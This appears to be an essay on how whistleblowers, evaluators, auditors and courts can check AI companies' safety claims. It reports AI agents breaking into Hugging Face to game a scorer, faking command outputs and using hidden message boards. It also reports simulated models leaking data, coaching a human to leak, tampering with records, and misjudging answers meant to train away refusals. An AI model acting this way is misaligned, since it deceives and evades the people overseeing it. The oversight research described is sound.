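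Judging whether a whistleblower was right is much harder in AI than in fraud cases. Fraud leaves accounts that investigators can check, and a settlement eventually puts a dollar figure on it. But if an AI researcher correctly warns that a model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, there is a 95% chance that no disaster follows and the warning looks like a false alarm. It also looks like one if the company listens and fixes the problem. Outsiders can't judge such warnings by what happens next, but they can check reports of specific facts, such as a company skipping a promised test, much as investigators check a report of fraud.

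Rewards would also need a different design, because a share of the money recovered gives an employee no reason to report a danger before it causes harm. A fixed payment could provide that reason, but an official would have to decide how much preventing a disaster was worth.

The case in the sample closest to AI safety is probably that of George Galatis, an engineer at the power company Northeast Utilities who came into conflict with management while trying to maintain safety standards. He appeared on the cover of *Time* and probably received a payment to leave, but his co-workers shunned him, and he said he would not do it again. Galatis could at least point to established standards, whereas many AI safety researchers have only their company's own framework.

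### How many people have to know?

Suppose n people know a fact, and each independently has a probability p of revealing it. The chance that any one of them stays silent is 1 − p, and the chance that they all do is (1 − p)^n. The chance that the fact comes out is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 2%, a fact known to 50 people has about a 64% chance of coming out, and one known to five people has about a 10% chance. The 2% is only an illustration. The fraud data can't supply a real figure because nobody counted how many employees knew about each fraud and kept quiet. But the formula shows why a few executives can hide a decision they made among themselves much more easily than a company can hide a widely known failure, even when nearly all its staff are discreet.

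Whistleblowers may also speak too late. If each of 50 people has a 2% chance of speaking over a year, there is only about an 8% chance that any of them will reveal the fact in the first month. By then the company may have released the model.

The formula assumes that people decide independently whether to speak, which colleagues rarely do. In the table, 50 people know something, and their average chance of speaking is 2%.

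| Situation | Chance that the fact comes out |
|---|---|
| Each person decides independently | 64% |
| Fear silences everyone at half of companies; at the rest, each person's chance is 4% | 44% |
| Fear silences everyone at nine companies in ten; at the rest, each person's chance is 20% | 10% |
| 25 people know one half of the story, 25 know the other, and outsiders need both | 16% |

Colleagues tend to sign the same contracts, hold the same equity and hear about the same dismissals, so whatever silences one of them probably silences most of the others. More witnesses therefore help much less at a company where employees are afraid than the basic formula implies.

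The last row describes compartmentalised work, in which each team knows only what it needs to. One team might know that a model failed a test, while another knows that the company reported a pass. The chance that at least one person in each team speaks is (1 − 0.98^25)², or about 16%. This is probably too high, because people who know only one of these facts may not realise there is anything to reveal.

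Colleagues also affect whether a person speaks out. In a larger group, each person may be less likely to disclose a fact because they expect someone else to do it. If each person's chance of speaking falls from 10% in a group of five to 1% in a group of 50, the chance that at least one person discloses the fact is about 40% in both groups. But one disclosure can lead to more, as when two of Jacob Coxon's colleagues at Anthropic added more specific claims after he resigned. These later disclosures make the public account fuller, but they don't make the first one more likely.

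### Reasons to doubt what insiders say

Most insiders see only part of what happens. A researcher who watches executives turn down her team's request for computing power may know nothing about the other requests they were weighing. Her account is good evidence that they refused, but weaker evidence of why. Other witnesses help most if they learned about the refusal separately, and add very little if they all heard about it from her.

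Some insiders have a grudge or something to gain. In 5 of the 17 named cases in the fraud study, the employee had also sued for wrongful dismissal, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the company had punished the employee for speaking out or the employee had spoken out in revenge. Ted Beatty, a management trainee at the energy company Dynegy, tried to profit from what he knew by betting against the company's shares, and stopped only when he realised this broke insider-trading rules. He then took his information to a short seller, a lawyer, a newspaper and the government, and all he got in return was a small consulting contract from the lawyer. Yet the Dynegy case passed all the study's filters, and the researchers credited Beatty with exposing the fraud.

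His case shows that someone with poor motives can have good information, but not that such people are usually right, because the study left out unsuccessful lawsuits. Motive matters less when the insider brings documents, although someone with a grudge can still choose which documents to bring.

Public warnings about AI are often vague. In *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), Platformer complained that the open letter on the right to warn came with almost no detail. Daniel Kokotajlo, an organiser of the letter, made only one specific complaint in the *New York Times* story about it, that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at the time. Platformer acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might have kept the signatories from saying more. That is a good reason for leaving out incidents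 and test results. But it doesn't answer Platformer's other criticism, that such letters include little about what safe development would look like in practice, because describing that doesn't require revealing secrets.

A fuller account might expose something dangerous or commercially valuable. An insider can often avoid this by reporting that a safeguard failed without explaining how to defeat it. This doesn't work when the secret is itself the problem, as with a model design that makes its reasoning harder to read. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal (2019) argues that whistleblower protection should counterbalance trade secrecy, which already protects companies' algorithms from scrutiny. This happens even in criminal trials, where courts have refused to let defendants see the code behind the evidence against them. Her argument is strongest for confidential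 reports to an official, which let outsiders check the company without revealing its secrets to rivals.

Leaks can also make a company share less with its own staff. If executives respond to a leak by cutting the number of people who know about test failures from 50 to five, the chance that the next failure leaks falls from 64% to 10% in the simple model. The company's safety may also suffer, because fewer people can connect one team's odd result with another's. OpenAI had this problem before the attack on Hugging Face, when one team saw a warning sign that the leaders responsible for incidents didn't recognise. Outsiders can't measure how much leaks add to this problem, since companies don't publish who has access to what information. A confidential report to a regulator gives executives less reason to restrict access than a newspaper story does.

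### Fewer witnesses

AI systems now do some of the work that employees used to do and see. Anthropic reported that its staff used Claude Opus 4.6 heavily as an agent for coding, data generation and other work. If five people directing AI agents replace a team of 50, the number of possible whistleblowers falls by 90%, even if the company hides nothing.

The company also loses employees who might have refused to take part. *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, by Purcell, Köbis and colleagues, summarises earlier experiments which suggest that people are more willing to ask an AI agent than a human one for profitable misconduct, and that the AI is more likely to comply. In their own experiment, people told a human or an AI agent how far to put profit ahead of accuracy when reporting dice rolls, and false reports could cost a charity money. They conclude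 that whistleblowers can contain the harm. But someone has to see the misconduct to report it, and a dice game is much easier to follow than an AI company's research.

AI agents leave very detailed logs, so there may be more evidence than before even though fewer people have seen it, but someone has to search the logs to find it. Anthropic (2026) used AI to search about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems, and found three. The search missed a set of transcripts, and a fourth case, from January 2026, came to light only in August, when the company was gathering material for METR.

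### Could AI systems report wrongdoing?

*AIs as Whistleblowers* argues that a company's AI systems could take over some of this role. They can already read files, staff messages and the logs of other AI systems. Developers could probably train them to investigate what they find and to report it only as confidently as the evidence allows. Unlike employees, AI systems also have no visas or unvested equity to lose and no mortgages to pay.

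Current models sometimes report wrongdoing without any such training. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 in a simulated Anthropic safety team under the name Atlas. In the simulation, the company was about to announce that a new model could withstand 150 rounds of a jailbreaking technique, but Atlas found an older test in which the model had failed at 15. Atlas took this to the head of evaluations, then the team lead, then the company's leadership. The leadership said they had seen the evidence and were going ahead, and Atlas accepted their decision.

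After the launch, the head of evaluations suddenly resigned and the old results disappeared from the shared drive. Atlas tried to email an outside audit group, but the system blocked the message. Atlas then gave the evidence to a junior researcher called Jenny, told her how a human could get it out, and helped her word an innocent-looking question for a channel that other AI companies could read. It also warned her that she could lose her job and said it wasn't asking her to be a whistleblower. The AI system that played the human characters had instructions never to suggest going outside the company, so Atlas came up with that plan itself. But Atlas's own instructions included "do the right thing, even when it's hard", and the scenario made outside channels easy to see.

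Lynch and colleagues ran a version of this scenario 20 times on each of 13 models. A model sent confidential information outside the company in 9 of the 260 runs, including three with Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers didn't count coaching a human, as Atlas did, because they had no reliable way to score it automatically. They had also searched for situations that produced this kind of behaviour, so the figures don't predict how often it would happen in a real office.

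The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) quotes Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, as saying that researchers can set up such scenarios to get a particular outcome and that Anthropic seems to have an incentive to call AI dangerous. His first point is a good reason to distrust the rates, but the 260 transcripts are public, so others can at least check what the models did. The Bureau used them to discover that the leader Atlas overruled was a fictional version of Dario Amodei, a detail Anthropic's 14,000-word post had left out.

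Models are at least as ready to help hide wrongdoing. In another of the simulations, the founder of a failing startup wanted to conceal a $35,000 payment to himself from his investors. GPT-5.5 removed the record at his request in some runs, but in others it disobeyed him by telling the lawyer handling the closure about the payment and warning the investors. Across the same 13 models, a model tampered with company records in 119 of the 260 runs. *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, which used a different set of staged misconduct, also found that reporting rates varied widely between model families. Outsiders therefore can't treat the absence of a report from an AI system as a sign that nothing is wrong.

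A model's report may also depend on how it expects people to use it. Lynch and colleagues showed models transcripts in which another model had refused an order on ethical grounds, and asked whether that model had followed its instructions. The right answer was always no. Claude Mythos Preview answered wrongly 86% of the time when told that the right answer would help train such refusals out of future models, and 17% of the time when told that the wrong answer would do so. A stricter definition of following instructions cut the 86% error rate to 7%, although the model then mostly declined to answer in the required form. The transcripts all involved values that Claude models tend to defend, so models from other developers, which did better here, might fail on different subjects. Human whistleblowers can also have motives that affect their reports, but every copy of a model may have the same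 motive.

That lack of independence is a serious weakness. The developer trains all copies of a model together and can retrain them together, which it can't do with employees. If it trains the model never to report the company, or blocks its messages as the simulated company did, it stops reports from every copy.

False alarms would be a problem even with an honest developer. Suppose AI agents carry out a million tasks, ten of which involve real misconduct. If they report nine of those ten but also wrongly report one in every thousand innocent tasks, investigators receive about 1,009 reports, fewer than 1% of which are correct. A company could reasonably have its own staff check such reports first, but those staff might work for the managers accused in them.

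Leading developers don't want their models to report wrongdoing on their own initiative. OpenAI's published rules explicitly forbid its models to act as whistleblowers. Under Anthropic's, Claude should raise concerns or decline to continue before it considers anything more drastic. Customers have good reason to prefer this, since few would give an AI system their files if it might send those files to the police by mistake. It is also unclear who would be responsible for such a report. Aengus Lynch told the Bureau that nobody had instructed Atlas to leak, but that it was hard to say the decision was entirely Jenny's, because much of what moved her to act came from the AI.

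In *Whistleblowing and the machine*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose rules for AI systems that report on the companies that make them. A report would have to go through an authorised channel and be consistent with the available evidence. It would normally go to the company's compliance staff first, then to an independent auditor and then to a regulator, but an urgent report could skip the compliance staff. An investigator would check the claim before anyone acted on it. The system would not report on its users in this way, because they have a right to privacy.

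Slavkovik and colleagues acknowledge that companies have little reason to build such a system, and that attackers could use a reporting channel to extract secrets. They also think the law needs to settle who is liable for a wrongful report and whether it protects the engineers who build the system. Their scheme would make random leaking less likely, but the company would still control the model, so someone outside would have to confirm that the company hadn't trained it to withhold reports.

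## What can check a company's account besides its insiders?

Both an AI company's account of itself and an employee's account of the company may be wrong, but outside evaluators, auditors, regulators and courts can check them against the company's records. How useful their findings are depends on who chooses the checker, what the checker may see, who may edit the findings, and what happens to the company if they are bad. The European Commission does well on all four counts on paper, but by early December 2026 its only public action had been to ask questions. Most checks so far have been voluntary.

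### Six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented voluntary check, because METR published the terms along with the findings. On 29 July 2026, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for METR to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists them: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test had contributed. METR had already proposed close versions of the first six in a general plan for investigating such incidents. OpenAI asked for the seventh, and the answer to it could shift some of the blame from the models to the test.

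The agreement left out three questions from METR's general plan: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, although its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and kept compromising the company's systems after 13 July.

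Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, on contract from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had planned to spend two, but OpenAI invited them back twice. They examined more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They had to ask OpenAI for data because they could not search its systems themselves. They also could not run the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

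A company that supplies the records can leave out the awkward ones. OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI ran a simpler, broader search and supplied 1,196 more, some of them duplicates. METR then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. This was a good test, because missing transcripts would have left messages with no known author. It would not have caught messages missing from the collection METR sampled, which also came from OpenAI.

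The investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so they left most of it to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken a small part in the attack. These agents made errors that the humans did not catch for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR could not rule out that the reading agents had lied. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents under investigation had faked the output of some of their own commands, although the cases METR found were only small, obvious tests of the technique.

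OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of its scope and terms. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private version, and cut some background on how the main model was trained and used. But METR could say whether the cuts mattered, and it wrote at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

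An evaluator that needs a company's permission to work can face a conflict of interest even if it isn't paid. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that it relies on good relationships with companies, and that the risk of discouraging them from inviting investigators "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

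### What METR added

OpenAI and METR published their reports on the same day. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) compared OpenAI's 37-page report with METR's 91-page report and found that OpenAI had left out its prompt to the agents and their actual messages to each other. METR quoted many of the messages and described the instructions in general terms.

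In July, OpenAI reported that its agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal solutions to a test, according to The Decoder. METR's most useful addition was its finding that the agents had a different main motive. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would check how they had got the answers. Hiding the answers more carefully would therefore not have removed this motive. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive humans, even when they were trying to tamper with their own records.

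The two reports are only a partial check on each other. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that METR's work informed its analysis. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no remit to confirm it. OpenAI calls METR's investigation independent, which is a fair description of how METR reached its conclusions, but OpenAI helped set the investigation's scope. OpenAI is still the only source for its explanation of why it took more than a week to notice the attack.

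### The promise of embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a company for weeks or months and can watch models during training and internal use, instead of testing a nearly finished model just before release. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluation. According to Koch et al., Sam Altman called "employee-like access" for evaluators "a great idea" the same day and pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

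Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA, says six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can challenge publicly without revealing the redacted material.

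Bargaining may have shaped these terms. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published, and one of its sources said Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about the limits on access.

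Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators. METR is the only one in the top tier, and the others have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators must be independent of the company, for example by holding no shares in it and receiving no funding from it.

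Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators stationing inspectors in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The daily access may be similar, but a bank can't choose or dismiss its inspectors. Anthropic chose METR, and no law requires it to let METR stay.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

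- Apollo Research will examine whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors.
- METR will look for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's tests may have missed, and assess whether OpenAI's own systems can recognise such behaviour.
- Transluce will review whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are good enough.
- Goodfire will study models' inner workings during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

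Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo may examine only the models, periods and questions it has agreed on with OpenAI, and may speak only to employees OpenAI has selected. OpenAI can withhold information for security, technical or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it is unflattering. Apollo can publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence published with them, so readers may learn that Apollo found a problem without being able to judge how serious it was.

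Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI picked credible partners for valuable work but has not met Altman's pledge of employee-level access. He seems right about the access, at least for Apollo, because an employee would not normally need permission to talk to a colleague. He also gives OpenAI credit for acting without being forced to. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* presents the plan as a response to political pressure, and notes that OpenAI linked it to its commitments under a White House accord.

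### What had started by December

Anthropic had signed an agreement with METR and given it access. OpenAI had signed agreements, but it is less clear how much work had begun. The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* reported that Apollo's start date was unknown when the project was announced. The scope of METR's second assessment was also unsettled. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes only a six-week pilot, and Transluce's study of how test results affect release decisions must wait until 2027.

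Outsiders had done other work at both companies in the meantime. On 22 October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. METR also published reviews of two chapters of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November.

Reviews of that kind start from the company's own argument. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes a review of Anthropic's February report for which METR saw five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. This material is enough to find a weak argument, but a reviewer could easily miss a problem the company had not mentioned or noticed.

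| Check | Who chooses the checker | What the checker may see | Who may edit the findings | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Hugging Face | OpenAI | Records OpenAI supplied, for seven questions | OpenAI, for anything non-public | Publicity |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Most of what its risk assessors see | Anthropic, in narrow categories that METR can dispute | Publicity |
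| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI | Agreed models, periods and questions | OpenAI, for supporting evidence | Publicity |
| European Commission | The law | Documents it demands, and the model itself | The Commission | Fines or restrictions |
| A lawsuit | The court system | Internal documents, if a judge orders the company to produce them | The judge, who may keep secrets sealed | Court orders, sometimes with penalties |

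### Audits and who pays for them

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. One of its four commitments is to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, and a company that broke it would face no legal penalty, though President Trump called it "morally binding". It also lets each company choose its own auditor.

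Illinois has gone further than California or New York with SB 315, which makes outside audits compulsory. This is a real advance, because the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer for an audit. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would also introduce audits of frontier developers, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). But a law that requires an audit may still let the company pick the auditor, and an auditor who sees only summaries will add little to them. A registry of auditors, such as California's, can help people find out who offers audits, though it can't by itself ensure that an auditor saw the right records.

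An auditor paid by the company it audits can lose that client by writing a critical report. Suppose an AI auditor expects to earn $5 million a year from a developer for five years, or $25 million in total. If a critical report carries a 40% chance of losing the client, honesty costs the auditor $10 million on average. Hiding the problem might carry a 5% chance of being exposed and losing $100 million, which averages $5 million. Silence is therefore cheaper unless the chance of exposure rises above 10%, and a whistleblower is one of the few people who can raise it.

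In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its financial auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Andersen approved accounts that Enron later had to correct, and both firms collapsed. The fees gave Andersen a strong reason to avoid a quarrel with its client, though they don't prove that its auditors knowingly overlooked fraud.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit. The company still pays its auditor, but the act put a committee of independent directors in charge of hiring the auditor and created a public body to inspect audit firms. These rules may partly explain why Dyck and colleagues found that auditors exposed a larger share of frauds after the act, though Arthur Andersen's collapse may also have frightened other firms into doing better work.

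AI audits could use the same safeguards, or a government could collect a fee from every developer and assign the auditors itself. Auditors would then no longer risk losing a client. If the law also guaranteed access, this would solve METR's problem of needing an invitation.

### When a safety statement is false

California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also must not mislead the public about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The ban does not cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the law's penalties.

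An early dispute shows how hard such a case could be. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" risk in cybersecurity. The group said that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level and that the company had not put them in place.

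OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied with the law. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only when a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work towards a goal for a long time without help. It said its tests and experts had not found this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex, but acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous. No court has ruled on the allegation. The law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, so OpenAI would have a fairly good defence if the wording is ambiguous, and companies have a reason to write vague frameworks.

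The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against deceptive business practices in any industry, and an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The investigation is not evidence that any of them lied. Because Anthropic is now a listed company, investors could also sue it under federal securities law if it misled them about safety in a way that affected the value of their shares.

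Two California lawsuits from November 2026 are about more than false statements. In the state's public nuisance and unfair competition case against OpenAI, the Attorney General blames an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro.

In the other case, four campaigning organisations (the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The plaintiffs allege that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm from systems they know they can't reliably control. They want a court order under California's unfair competition law.

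Much of the complaint's evidence comes from the companies themselves. It cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", and a warning in Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

No court has decided whether the companies broke the law in either case, or whether unfair competition law allows a judge to restrain AI development. The four organisations may also have to show that they lost money or property, as that law normally requires of private plaintiffs. If either case goes ahead, the plaintiffs could ask the court to order the companies to release internal documents. Outsiders could learn more from those documents than from the eventual judgment, although their release might take years.

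### Why checkers and insiders need each other

An evaluator with access to millions of records still has to know which ones to read. Suppose a company has 10,000 test runs, and 20 of them show a model evading its controls. An evaluator who has time to read 100 runs and picks them at random has a 1% chance of picking each of the 20, so her chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. If an employee tells her that the evasions all occurred in one group of 500 runs, she can pick her 100 from that group. Her chance of picking each of the 20 is then 20%, and her chance of seeing at least one is about 99%.

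Several researchers at OpenAI told METR's investigators that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, outside the period under investigation. Another pointed out that OpenAI had trained agents to work together in some situations, which might explain why they accepted assignments from one another. METR could not investigate this possibility because it was out of scope, but it could tell readers about it.

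Staff will give fewer hints like these if they think talking to an evaluator is dangerous, and some may have concluded that it is after OpenAI dismissed its own technical contact for METR. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI knows which employees Apollo can interview, so someone who gives a damaging answer may be easy to identify. Anthropic's approach is better because it told staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, though an employee would still want to know what happens if a manager later decides they shared too much.

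Whistleblowers need evaluators just as much. When members of OpenAI's Superalignment team said that executives had refused their requests for computing power, outsiders could compare several people's accounts but could not see the requests. An evaluator with access to the budget records could have confirmed the refusals and found out how OpenAI calculated the promised 20%. If the San Francisco engineer reported the skipped test, an evaluator with access to the test records could confirm her account or clear the company within days.
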